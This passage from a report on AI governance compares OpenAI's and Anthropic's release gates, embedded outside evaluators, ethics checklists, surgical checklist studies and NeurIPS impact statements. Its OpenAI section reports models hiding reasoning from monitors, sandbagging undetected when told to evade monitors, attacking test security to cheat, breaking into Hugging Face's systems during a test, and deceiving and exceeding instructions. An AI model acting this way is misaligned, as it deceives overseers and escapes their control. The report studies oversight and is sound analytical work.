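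For privacy, Meta asks for more than a form. It says it places privacy specialists in product groups, has product teams spend six to eight weeks on privacy planning twice a year, and makes privacy a core part of engineers' performance evaluations. Krieger's complaint about incentives may be partly out of date, though Meta does not say how much privacy counts against a fast launch. Meta has given developers some real responsibility for privacy, but it describes no similar measures for misinformation or harm to minors. For those harms, the new system looks much closer to the self-assessment some governments ask of their own agencies.

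Meta could ask developers for more thought, with little extra work, by adding one open question about who the feature could hurt and how, and requiring them to answer it without AI. If each answer took a developer half an hour to write and a reviewer ten minutes to read, 1,800 projects a month would need 900 hours of developers' time and 300 hours of reviewers' time, or about two full-time reviewers. Answers that revealed a serious problem would take much longer to deal with, but Meta says it wants its experts to spend their time on those cases.

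## OpenAI: safety staff spread across teams, with a gate before release

Meta stopped requiring a human reviewer for most launches. OpenAI kept a gate before release and made it stricter, but between 2024 and 2026 it closed three separate teams that worked on safety or on the company's mission. Critics took the closures as a sign that OpenAI cared less about safety. They may be right, but none of the three teams decided whether a product could ship.

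### Three closed teams

| Team | Closed | What it worked on | Where its staff went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | Research on controlling AI systems far more capable than people | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for such systems | Economists to the chief economist, the rest to various teams |
| Mission alignment | By February 2026 | Promoting the company's mission | Various teams |

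OpenAI created the Superalignment team in July 2023 under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the team's work over four years. Both leaders resigned in May 2024. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply into its research to help the company reach its safety goals.

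Leike described the situation differently in posts on X. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

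A company with the wrong priorities can neglect specialists as easily when they sit with developers as when they form a separate team, but the neglect of a separate team is easier to notice. OpenAI had made a specific promise about one problem, so Leike could complain that his team was short of computing power and reporters could check. Once the researchers had joined other teams, outsiders had a much harder time finding out how much computing power went to the same work.

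OpenAI's reason for the change has some merit too. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the better behaviour of a later model, GPT-6 Astra, partly to more careful grading during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The people who train the model decide how to grade it, so a separate team that invented a better method would still have to persuade them to use it.

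The AGI Readiness team was named after artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Its leader, Miles Brundage, wrote when he left that no leading laboratory, including OpenAI, was ready for it, and that the world wasn't either. He wanted more freedom to publish and more independence. Advisers on a company's payroll lack both, whether or not the company keeps their team.

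The third team, mission alignment, had the least to do with review. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI created the team in 2024 to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". A spokesperson told TechCrunch that this was a routine reorganisation and that the team had helped staff and the public understand the mission. Closing the team probably had little effect on how OpenAI tests its models.

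A change in who supervises safety staff may matter more than any of the closures. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, relaying a report by The Information, states that in 2026 OpenAI put safety under its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and security under its president, Greg Brockman. The site is not a strong source, but if it is right, the executive who runs research also supervises people who judge whether the results are safe. The EU code of practice calls for a separate executive to monitor risk, so OpenAI would need someone other than Chen in that role.

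### From the first test to the board

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the rules for releasing a model, and its April 2025 version explains who decides. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to show how the company complies with new laws, does not replace the Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, so some details may have changed.

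The framework covers three dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. For each, OpenAI defines a "High" and a "Critical" level of capability. A model at the High level needs protections before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

OpenAI's own staff run the tests, beginning with automated ones and adding more detailed expert studies where necessary. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff appointed by the company's leaders. The group judges whether the model has reached a threshold. If it has, the group reads a second report about the protections and advises whether they are good enough.

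The chief executive or their delegate then makes the decision and does not have to wait for the group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could also delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

The Safety Advisory Group is therefore a review team that only advises, and Altman decides on releases. OpenAI at least names the person who decides, which many companies do not. But Altman also has to raise money and keep up with rivals. The board's committee is further from those pressures, though it relies heavily on what managers tell it.

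The framework also lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another company releases a dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI must announce the change and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. This is easier to defend than a secret exception, but it could weaken the requirements for release just when Altman is under the most pressure to launch.

### GPT-6 Astra's release

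In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply these rules to Astra, a model that might have reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company "cannot rule out" that the model had critical abilities in cyberattacks. OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

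OpenAI was also dealing with an accident in which its AI agents, during a test of hacking skills, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve security, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which had just insisted that it did not need to slow down because its own protections were good enough.

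On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also judged the protections sufficient and released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

Some of the evidence for release was strong. OpenAI built a test modelled on the accident, in which a model facing very hard tasks could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual protections, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. In another test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol.

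OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was better than Sol at keeping incriminating statements out of its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because it broke safety restrictions less often when nobody had told it to misbehave. That may have been the right judgement, but OpenAI made it about its own product, using tests it had largely designed.

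The Hugging Face accident exposed a different weakness. OpenAI was still testing the model that caused it, so a gate before release could not have prevented the break-in. Microsoft had a similar gap when an old signing key stayed in use long after any review. OpenAI responded to the accident by adding an earlier gate, an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it. An aligned model does what its developers and users intend and stays within the limits they set.

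### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported that it had dropped the plan, the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what someone had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Internal testing revealed these problems, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

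OpenAI's own staff therefore found the problem, but it isn't clear who made the decision. If the company followed its framework, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and Altman or someone he chose accepted it. Or the developers may have given up on the model before anyone asked for formal approval, in which case it never reached the gate. The best evidence that the gate works would be a case in which Altman or the developers wanted to launch and the reviewers prevailed.

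Deception had become relevant to one of the framework's three dangers, though it is not itself one of the three. According to OpenAI, a model with Astra's hacking skills could do severe cyber harm either through misuse by people or by taking unauthorised actions itself. OpenAI therefore requires such models to meet a very high standard of alignment before release. GPT-6.1 Astra presumably had similar skills, so a tendency to deceive and exceed its instructions would have counted against it under the framework too.

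One stopped release shows that OpenAI's process can block a model, but it is much weaker evidence that the process catches most unsafe models. Suppose a company considers releasing three unsafe models in a year. A strict gate that stops 90% of unsafe models would almost certainly stop at least one of them, but a lax gate that stops only 20% would still have a 49% chance of doing so. At least one stopped release is therefore only about twice as likely under the strict gate, even though the lax gate lets through eight times as many unsafe models on average.

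The decision was also easier because OpenAI still had new products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. Google's leaders, by contrast, had no comparable chatbot on the market when they overruled the reviewers who objected to Bard. OpenAI's safety and commercial interests also mostly aligned, since customers don't want an agent that lies about its work or opens applications without permission.

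In an earlier case, OpenAI had to decide whether to release a model when the evidence conflicted. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and made it excessively flattering. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI launched it, then withdrew it within days. The company later called the launch the wrong decision and promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception, as grounds for blocking a release.

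OpenAI may have learned from that mistake, and the new rule may be partly why it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Or the gate may block models with faults that annoy customers but let through those with faults customers enjoy. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how many models OpenAI's reviewers objected to, how many of those it released anyway, and what serious problems appeared in the models it approved.

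### Checks during training

On the day it confirmed the decision, OpenAI also published guidelines for an earlier check. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to document why a training run is safe before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI described this as a goal and had not finished the framework for putting it into practice.

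In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the company's protections into three stages: research, use inside the company and release to the public. During research, OpenAI keeps models in closed test environments. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the company trains models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

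At the second stage, OpenAI tests a model's alignment and closely monitors how it behaves when staff use it. At the third, it adds protections against misuse and the model's own errors for many more users. OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter requirements are slowing releases, but it still released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Earlier checks make it easier to admit a mistake. Suppose that in week three of a ten-week training run, a grading fault starts rewarding the model for hiding its errors. If staff notice in week four, OpenAI loses about a week of work. If they notice just before launch, it may have to repeat seven weeks of training and miss the launch date, so managers have more reason to tolerate the fault.

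These checks also give more of the work to developers, who control the grading and the test environments. The value of the checks depends on someone noticing the fault. A 35-second stop would be very useful during another break-in, once an alarm has sounded, but it would do little about a model that misleads its graders, because nobody would know to order the stop.

### Assessors from outside

OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its account of external testing. Those testers generally saw little of how OpenAI had trained a model or what its own tests had found. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and Altman made a similar promise.

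Anthropic acted first, announcing in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI made agreements with four organisations in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will look for signs that OpenAI's models secretly work against the company. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests measure what they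 are supposed to.

The fourth, Goodfire, studies what happens inside models as they work. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to fix problems during training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment. Working this closely with OpenAI may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders less reason to trust the company's claims than an independent assessment would.

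| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff on site for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, much as an employee has | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and records of earlier runs |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information |
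| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, and METR can disclose that it made redactions | Two reports, which can explain how redactions affect the conclusions | One report, with no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The main difference is access. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages.

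Apollo's team may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This could discourage the engineers an assessor most needs to hear from. Someone who thinks a manager has ignored a test result may not want the company to know about the conversation, particularly if their work visa depends on the job.

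Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

A company might reasonably start with a few weeks of limited access, because assessors could see trade secrets and security details that would help rivals or hackers. But Altman had promised more. Although Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and praised the choice of assessors, he concluded that OpenAI had not kept that promise.

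### METR's first assessment at Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement had already produced a report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

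Even so, the access revealed something the public could not otherwise have learned. In August, Anthropic had reported that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR found in the private version of that report that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and that the company considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

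Nothing in Anthropic's announcement was false, and the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. The difference still matters, because governments and rivals use such statements to judge how urgently they need to act. A reviewer who sees only what a company publishes cannot tell when it has made an uncertain result sound more reassuring than it is.

In September, before the team moved in, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit. Gyges also argues that METR is too small and has only the authority Anthropic gives it.

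METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic's wording is some evidence against the first complaint. The last complaint is harder to answer. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Anthropic could end METR's access after an embarrassing report, though this would damage its reputation somewhat. METR's staff know they could lose access when they decide what to write.

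### Who holds the gate at Anthropic

Anthropic's equivalent of the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2025 version, staff test a model and write reports on its dangerous capabilities and the protections against them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide together whether to go ahead. They must share the decision and the reports with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of its directors.

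Amodei therefore shares the decision with a named colleague, while Altman at OpenAI receives advice from a committee. The colleague is a safeguard only if they are willing to refuse. In 2025 that colleague was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, who understood the models as well as anyone but had helped lead the research that produced them.

None of the outside assessors can stop a release at either company. Transluce has the most direct access to a body that can, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. It can take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, which will also receive its complete findings. Committee members, who otherwise rely on OpenAI's managers, will have evidence that those managers did not write, including anything Transluce learns about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

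The public will not see that part. If Transluce had examined GPT-6.1 Astra under the same terms, it could not have published the results, because OpenAI never released the model.

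## Ethics checklists and codes of conduct

An ethics checklist is a set of questions or steps about ethical risk that a team works through during development. A code of conduct sets out more general principles that a company or profession expects its members to follow. Both are cheap and neither needs a review team, so they appeal to companies that want developers to take responsibility for harm themselves. A startup with 15 employees can give its developers a checklist even though it cannot run a safety advisory group or host outside assessors.

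### What the checklists ask

The software company DrivenData publishes an ethics checklist called Deon. With one command, a developer can add a file of its 21 questions to a project, ranging from how data is collected to how the finished model is used. DrivenData's *An ethics checklist for data scientists* recommends doing this as the first step. The checklist pairs its questions with real cases, and anyone who proposes a new question must cite a published example of harm caused by neglecting it.

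Microsoft's checklist is longer and covers only fairness. *AI Fairness Checklist* (Madaio et al.) divides a system's life into six stages, which are envision, define, prototype, build, launch and evolve. For each stage, it suggests meetings, such as design reviews and code reviews, where a team could go through the items. The table paraphrases each list's items as they would apply to the developers of a model that ranks job applicants.

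| Decision | Deon | Microsoft's fairness checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build the model | No question | Should this system exist, and should it use AI? |
| What the model predicts | Have we considered the effects of optimising for this measure? | Can we justify the assumptions behind this choice? |
| Errors by group | Have we tested for unequal error rates? | How large a gap will we accept, and does the model stay within it? |
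| Use after release | Do we have a clear plan to monitor the model and its effects? | Do people still use it as we expected, and does it still meet our fairness criteria? |
| A harm the team cannot remove | Have we discussed with our organisation how to respond if the model harms users? | Record why, make a contingency plan and consider abandoning the project |

A team can truthfully tick many of Deon's questions without changing anything. Developers who test the hiring model and find that it leaves out far more capable women than men can still tick the question about testing for unequal error rates. DrivenData acknowledges this and says the items are meant to "provoke discussion among good-faith actors". Microsoft's list is more demanding because a team must decide what gap it would accept and revise the system if the gap is larger. But the team sets its own limit, and neither list gives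 anyone the power to stop a release.

A checklist reduces harm only if developers notice a problem they would have missed, discuss it and change the design, and the change helps the people affected. A study may measure any one of these four outcomes, and an improvement in an early one may not lead to an improvement in later ones. For example, a team that notices 60 problems instead of 40 but has time to fix only ten will still fix ten, though it may choose more serious ones.

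### What practitioners wanted from a checklist

Checklists that outsiders impose have often failed. In the 1980s airline pilots skipped items they thought other checks already covered, and several crashes followed. Madaio, Stark and colleagues therefore designed Microsoft's fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, more than half of them product managers, data scientists or machine learning engineers (*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, 2020).

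The researchers interviewed 14 people about how they handled fairness, while a group at Microsoft drafted a first version of the checklist. The researchers then held 27 workshops with 38 people, who used sticky notes to suggest rewording, adding or removing items and coloured dots to mark which items would be easy or difficult to do. The workshops ran in two rounds, and the researchers revised the checklist after each.

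Most participants' companies had no regular process for fairness, so it depended on someone speaking up. One participant felt like "the annoying squeaky wheel" because there was no set point for raising concerns. Another wanted something like the "big red button" in software security, which anyone could press without being labelled a troublemaker. A checklist could help such people by making raising a problem part of the procedure instead of a personal complaint.

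One participant had seen this happen with accessibility, making products usable by people with disabilities. A checklist made it clear what teams had to do, no matter who asked for the review. At first teams released products despite accessibility problems, but later they delayed releases to fix them. The story is encouraging, but it is one person's recollection, and the teams' attitude to delaying releases also had to change.

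Others expected the checklist to become a box-ticking exercise. One remembered people who had completed a security compliance list and wrongly concluded that their software was secure. Another thought that any numerical target would be easy to game. The final list therefore contains no fixed thresholds, although an automatic fairness test needs one. Teams are meant to set their own, but a manager in a hurry has a reason to choose a lenient one.

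Participants also wanted checklist items that fit into their existing meetings and that they could adapt to their product. Madaio, Chen and colleagues returned to the problem of adapting checklists in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, because a checklist general enough for every system may be too vague to use on any of them.

Checklist items on consulting affected groups and monitoring fairness after launch looked especially hard to carry out. Teams did not know how to consult the groups a system might affect, particularly when paying customers had more influence. After launch, they typically tracked a product's speed, revenue and number of users but not its fairness, even if they had tested fairness beforehand.

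Many participants thought a checklist would work only if leaders made fairness a priority. One said it was "magic" when a chief technology officer said staff should think about ethics, because someone with authority had finally asked for it. This participant could write and publicise a list of questions, but could not make an organisation of a thousand people use it.

Participants were making informed predictions about a checklist they had not yet used on a product. Madaio and colleagues planned pilot studies with teams to see how it worked in practice. Their interviews are better evidence of why teams might ignore a checklist than of what happens when teams use one.

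### An experiment with a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and updated it in 2018. The ACM intends the code to guide decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affects the decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States.

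Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them access to the full text. Everyone then read 11 scenarios, several adapted from dilemmas that programmers had posted online, and for each chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

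In one scenario, a developer could copy company data to a personal drive to work at home, or stay late at the office. Staying late was the choice of 84% of professionals in both groups: 41 of the 49 who had seen the code and 47 of the 56 who had not. The difference between those who had seen the code and those who had not was not statistically significant in any of the 11 scenarios, for either students or professionals. The result for students was the same when the researchers counted only those who had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the page about the company.

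The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. If half of the professionals would choose an action without the code, a study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the code moves that share by at least about 26 percentage points. The researchers also corrected for testing 11 scenarios, which makes a change even harder to detect. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared the code with a vaguer reminder rather than with no reminder.

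Participants reported what they would do, and no manager or deadline made the better action harder to take. A code might be more useful to an engineer who already wants to refuse an order and needs something to cite, but the experiment did not test this.

Research in other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect. They also cite a 1996 study in which Susan Harrington found that codes did little to prevent staff from misusing computers, and that people's tendency to deny responsibility mattered more. A developer who denies responsibility for a harm can agree with the whole code and still think the relevant part applies to someone else.

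Familiar cases may be more persuasive than principles. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's pollution only when it detected an official test. Nineteen students recognised the story, and none of them would have written such software. The other students were significantly more willing to write it. However, knowing about the case may not explain this difference, because students who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

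More specific guidance may also work better. On the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues' teams of AI agents did better with a written safety specification, which described the program they were building, whereas the ACM code has to cover all of computing. Human developers may also find it easier to act on "catch 95% of sepsis cases" than on "avoid harm".

### Two studies of surgical checklists

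Surgery offers much better measurements of checklists' effects, because hospitals count deaths. The idea for Deon also came from surgery. DrivenData drew heavily on O'Reilly's essay *of oaths and checklists*, which was inspired by the surgeon Atul Gawande's book about checklists. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports the best-known trial of a surgical checklist, which Gawande helped carry out in eight hospitals around the world.

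The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The team pauses to go through it before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Staff confirm aloud the patient's identity and operation, whether the patient has had antibiotics in the past hour, and whether every sponge and needle is accounted for. They also introduce themselves by name and role.

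Surgical checklists then spread quickly. Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one, and *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared results before and after 101 hospitals adopted theirs.

| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Size before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 operations |
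| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| Patients who went home the same day | About 10% | About 61% |
| How hospitals introduced the list | A local leader, support from management, training and feedback on weak points | Varied, with no required team training |

Both falls in the eight-hospital study were statistically significant, and neither fall in Ontario was.

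The way hospitals introduced the checklist may explain much of the difference. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using it in 99% or 100% of operations. According to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, doubts such figures. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory, but where staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Deaths fell only among patients whose checklists were fully completed, though staff may also find it easier to finish a checklist when a patient is not in immediate danger. Training alone does not fully explain the difference, because 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals ran some kind of educational programme or special effort.

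Ontario's patients were also at much lower risk, so there were fewer deaths for the checklist to prevent. Even in the 2009 study, the fall in deaths from 0.9% to 0.6% at the four hospitals in rich countries was not statistically significant.

The 2009 study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no control group, and staff knew that researchers were watching the results. At one hospital, staff already completed all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients. That share hardly changed, but complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The conversations may have helped in ways that the six steps did not capture, or something else at the hospital may have improved.

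The Ontario study's results are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so the study doesn't show that checklists are useless either. If the small fall in deaths was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, also found that results varied.

The most plausible reading is that a surgical checklist can save lives when staff stop and talk, but that requiring hospitals to report its use does not ensure that staff do so. A company that counts completed ethics checklists could repeat Ontario's mistake by assuming that a completed checklist means staff discussed the issues.

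Developers also have a harder task than surgical teams. A sponge count has a right answer, the whole surgical team is in the room, and most serious complications appear within weeks. Developers of a hiring model seldom have any of these advantages. Madaio and colleagues think structural engineering is a closer comparison, because engineers use checklists to make sure the right people have met and discussed risks that nobody could list in advance. Little research exists on how well those checklists work.

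### Who the toolkits expect to do the work

Checklists are one kind of ethics toolkit, along with software for measuring bias, worksheets and cards for group exercises. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) examined 27 toolkits, including Deon, to find out who their makers expected to do the ethics work and with what authority. Technology companies helped produce 16 of them. Michael Madaio had led the work on Microsoft's fairness checklist, so the paper was partly a criticism from inside the field.

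Most of the toolkits treated ethics as technical work for individual developers and data scientists. They often urged teams to consult the people a system might harm, but rarely explained how to find those people or what to do if they objected. One bias-measuring tool labeled a model fair if it passed every fairness metric. Other toolmakers acknowledged that their metrics could not capture every aspect of fairness.

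The toolkits also tended to assume that developers could act on what they found. DrivenData addresses Deon to "developers that have influence over how data science gets done", but Wong and colleagues doubt that many developers have much influence. The design firm IDEO tells companies in a set of cards that every team member should feel able to call for a pause, but the cards do not give employees the power to do so. Only one of the 27 toolkits offered resources to help staff organise and gain more say over their work.

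This is a serious omission, because some developers do notice harm. The engineer who resigned over the insurance software had already raised the problem and suggested a solution. A checklist would only have recorded that he knew. Wong and colleagues cite the sociologist Susan Silbey's criticism that companies in dangerous industries often place responsibility for safety on the workers with the least power. A checklist can similarly place responsibility for ethics on a junior developer, or on the contractor who ends up with the team's ethics forms.

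The checklists' makers have a partial defence. DrivenData writes that data scientists alone should not decide what is ethical, and that their discussions should be part of a wider organisational commitment. Microsoft tells teams in its checklist to raise certain risky uses with the company's leaders. Wong and colleagues studied the toolkits' written instructions but did not observe teams using them. Some companies may supply the missing authority themselves. For example, a company could refuse to release a model until a named executive has answered each objection the developers wrote on the checklist.

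### Evidence for the four outcomes

There is fairly good evidence that prompts help developers notice problems, but weaker evidence that checklists do. In Braz and colleagues' code review experiment, asking reviewers to focus on security helped a great deal, and adding a checklist made no significant difference. A company might therefore get most of the benefit of prompting by asking developers one direct question.

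Some recent tools try to help people think of harms that a fixed list would miss. *AI LEGO* (Wu et al., 2025) combines a checklist for each stage of development with a language model that suggests who a design might affect and what their lives are like. It is meant to help designers and other staff who are not AI developers spot bad choices early. In *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025) worked with practitioners to build a tool meant to fit ordinary software work and tried it in a small study in the American self-driving car industry.

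Results from volunteers may not apply to the developers who most need prompting, because someone who thinks responsible AI (RAI) is irrelevant to their model is unlikely to sign up. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) points out that people who already care about the subject are more likely to volunteer for such tests, and that earlier studies did not account for their motivation.

There is less evidence that checklists make developers discuss problems. Participants in Madaio and colleagues' study expected them to. The researchers also cite studies in which, after hospitals introduced surgical checklists, nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns and surgeons were more likely to listen. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) describes a course that does not rely on the checklist to start a conversation. Practitioners use it to find a starting point, and the course then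 has them debate the questions in groups so that they do not mistake a completed list for compliance.

There is even less evidence that ethics checklists and codes change designs. The accessibility story is one person's account, and the ACM experiment measured only intentions, which showed no detectable change. In the eight-hospital surgery study, researchers could observe behaviour, and the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%. An ethics checklist might similarly change what developers do if its items were as specific, for example "compare error rates for men and women before each release".

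The evidence on whether checklists reduce harm comes from surgery, and it is mixed. Neither the fairness checklist study nor the ACM experiment measured effects on the people who use a system or are subject to it. A developer who claims that a checklist made a product safer therefore needs evidence from the product itself, such as a smaller gap in error rates between groups or fewer substantiated complaints from users.

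Urbach and colleagues noted in 2014 that no one had tested a surgical checklist in a randomised trial, although hospitals could have done so by introducing it at some sites before others. A large technology company could run such a trial more easily, by giving an ethics checklist to half of its teams, chosen at random, and to the rest a year later. Reviewers who did not know which teams had the checklist could count the problems each team recorded, the design changes it made and the faults that remained at release. If the teams with the checklist recorded more problems but released just as many faults, the company would know to check whether deadlines or a lack of authority had kept them from fixing what they found. It could do this before adding more questions to the checklist.

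## Impact statements and impact reviews

Some institutions make developers write about the consequences of their work instead of completing a checklist. The text may be a single paragraph or an *impact assessment*, a longer account of whom a system may affect, how it may harm them and what its developers will do about it. Writing usually takes more thought than completing a checklist, but a paragraph that nobody acts on may achieve no more than a checklist would. Some conferences only publish the text. A funder may withhold money until the answers improve, a company may hold back a release, and a government may use the answers to decide which rules a system must meet.

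### NeurIPS and the broader impact statement

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began requiring every paper to include a statement on the work's broader impact, including possible harm to society. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that it did not apply to them. Reviewers could refer a paper to a group of ethics experts, but the conference set no standard for the statement itself.

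Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers accepted that year. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, some with just the words "Not applicable". The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for papers on applications. Authors used words meaning "positive" an average of 4.6 times per statement and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times, though Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure. They also cite a survey in which the vast majority of authors spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one.

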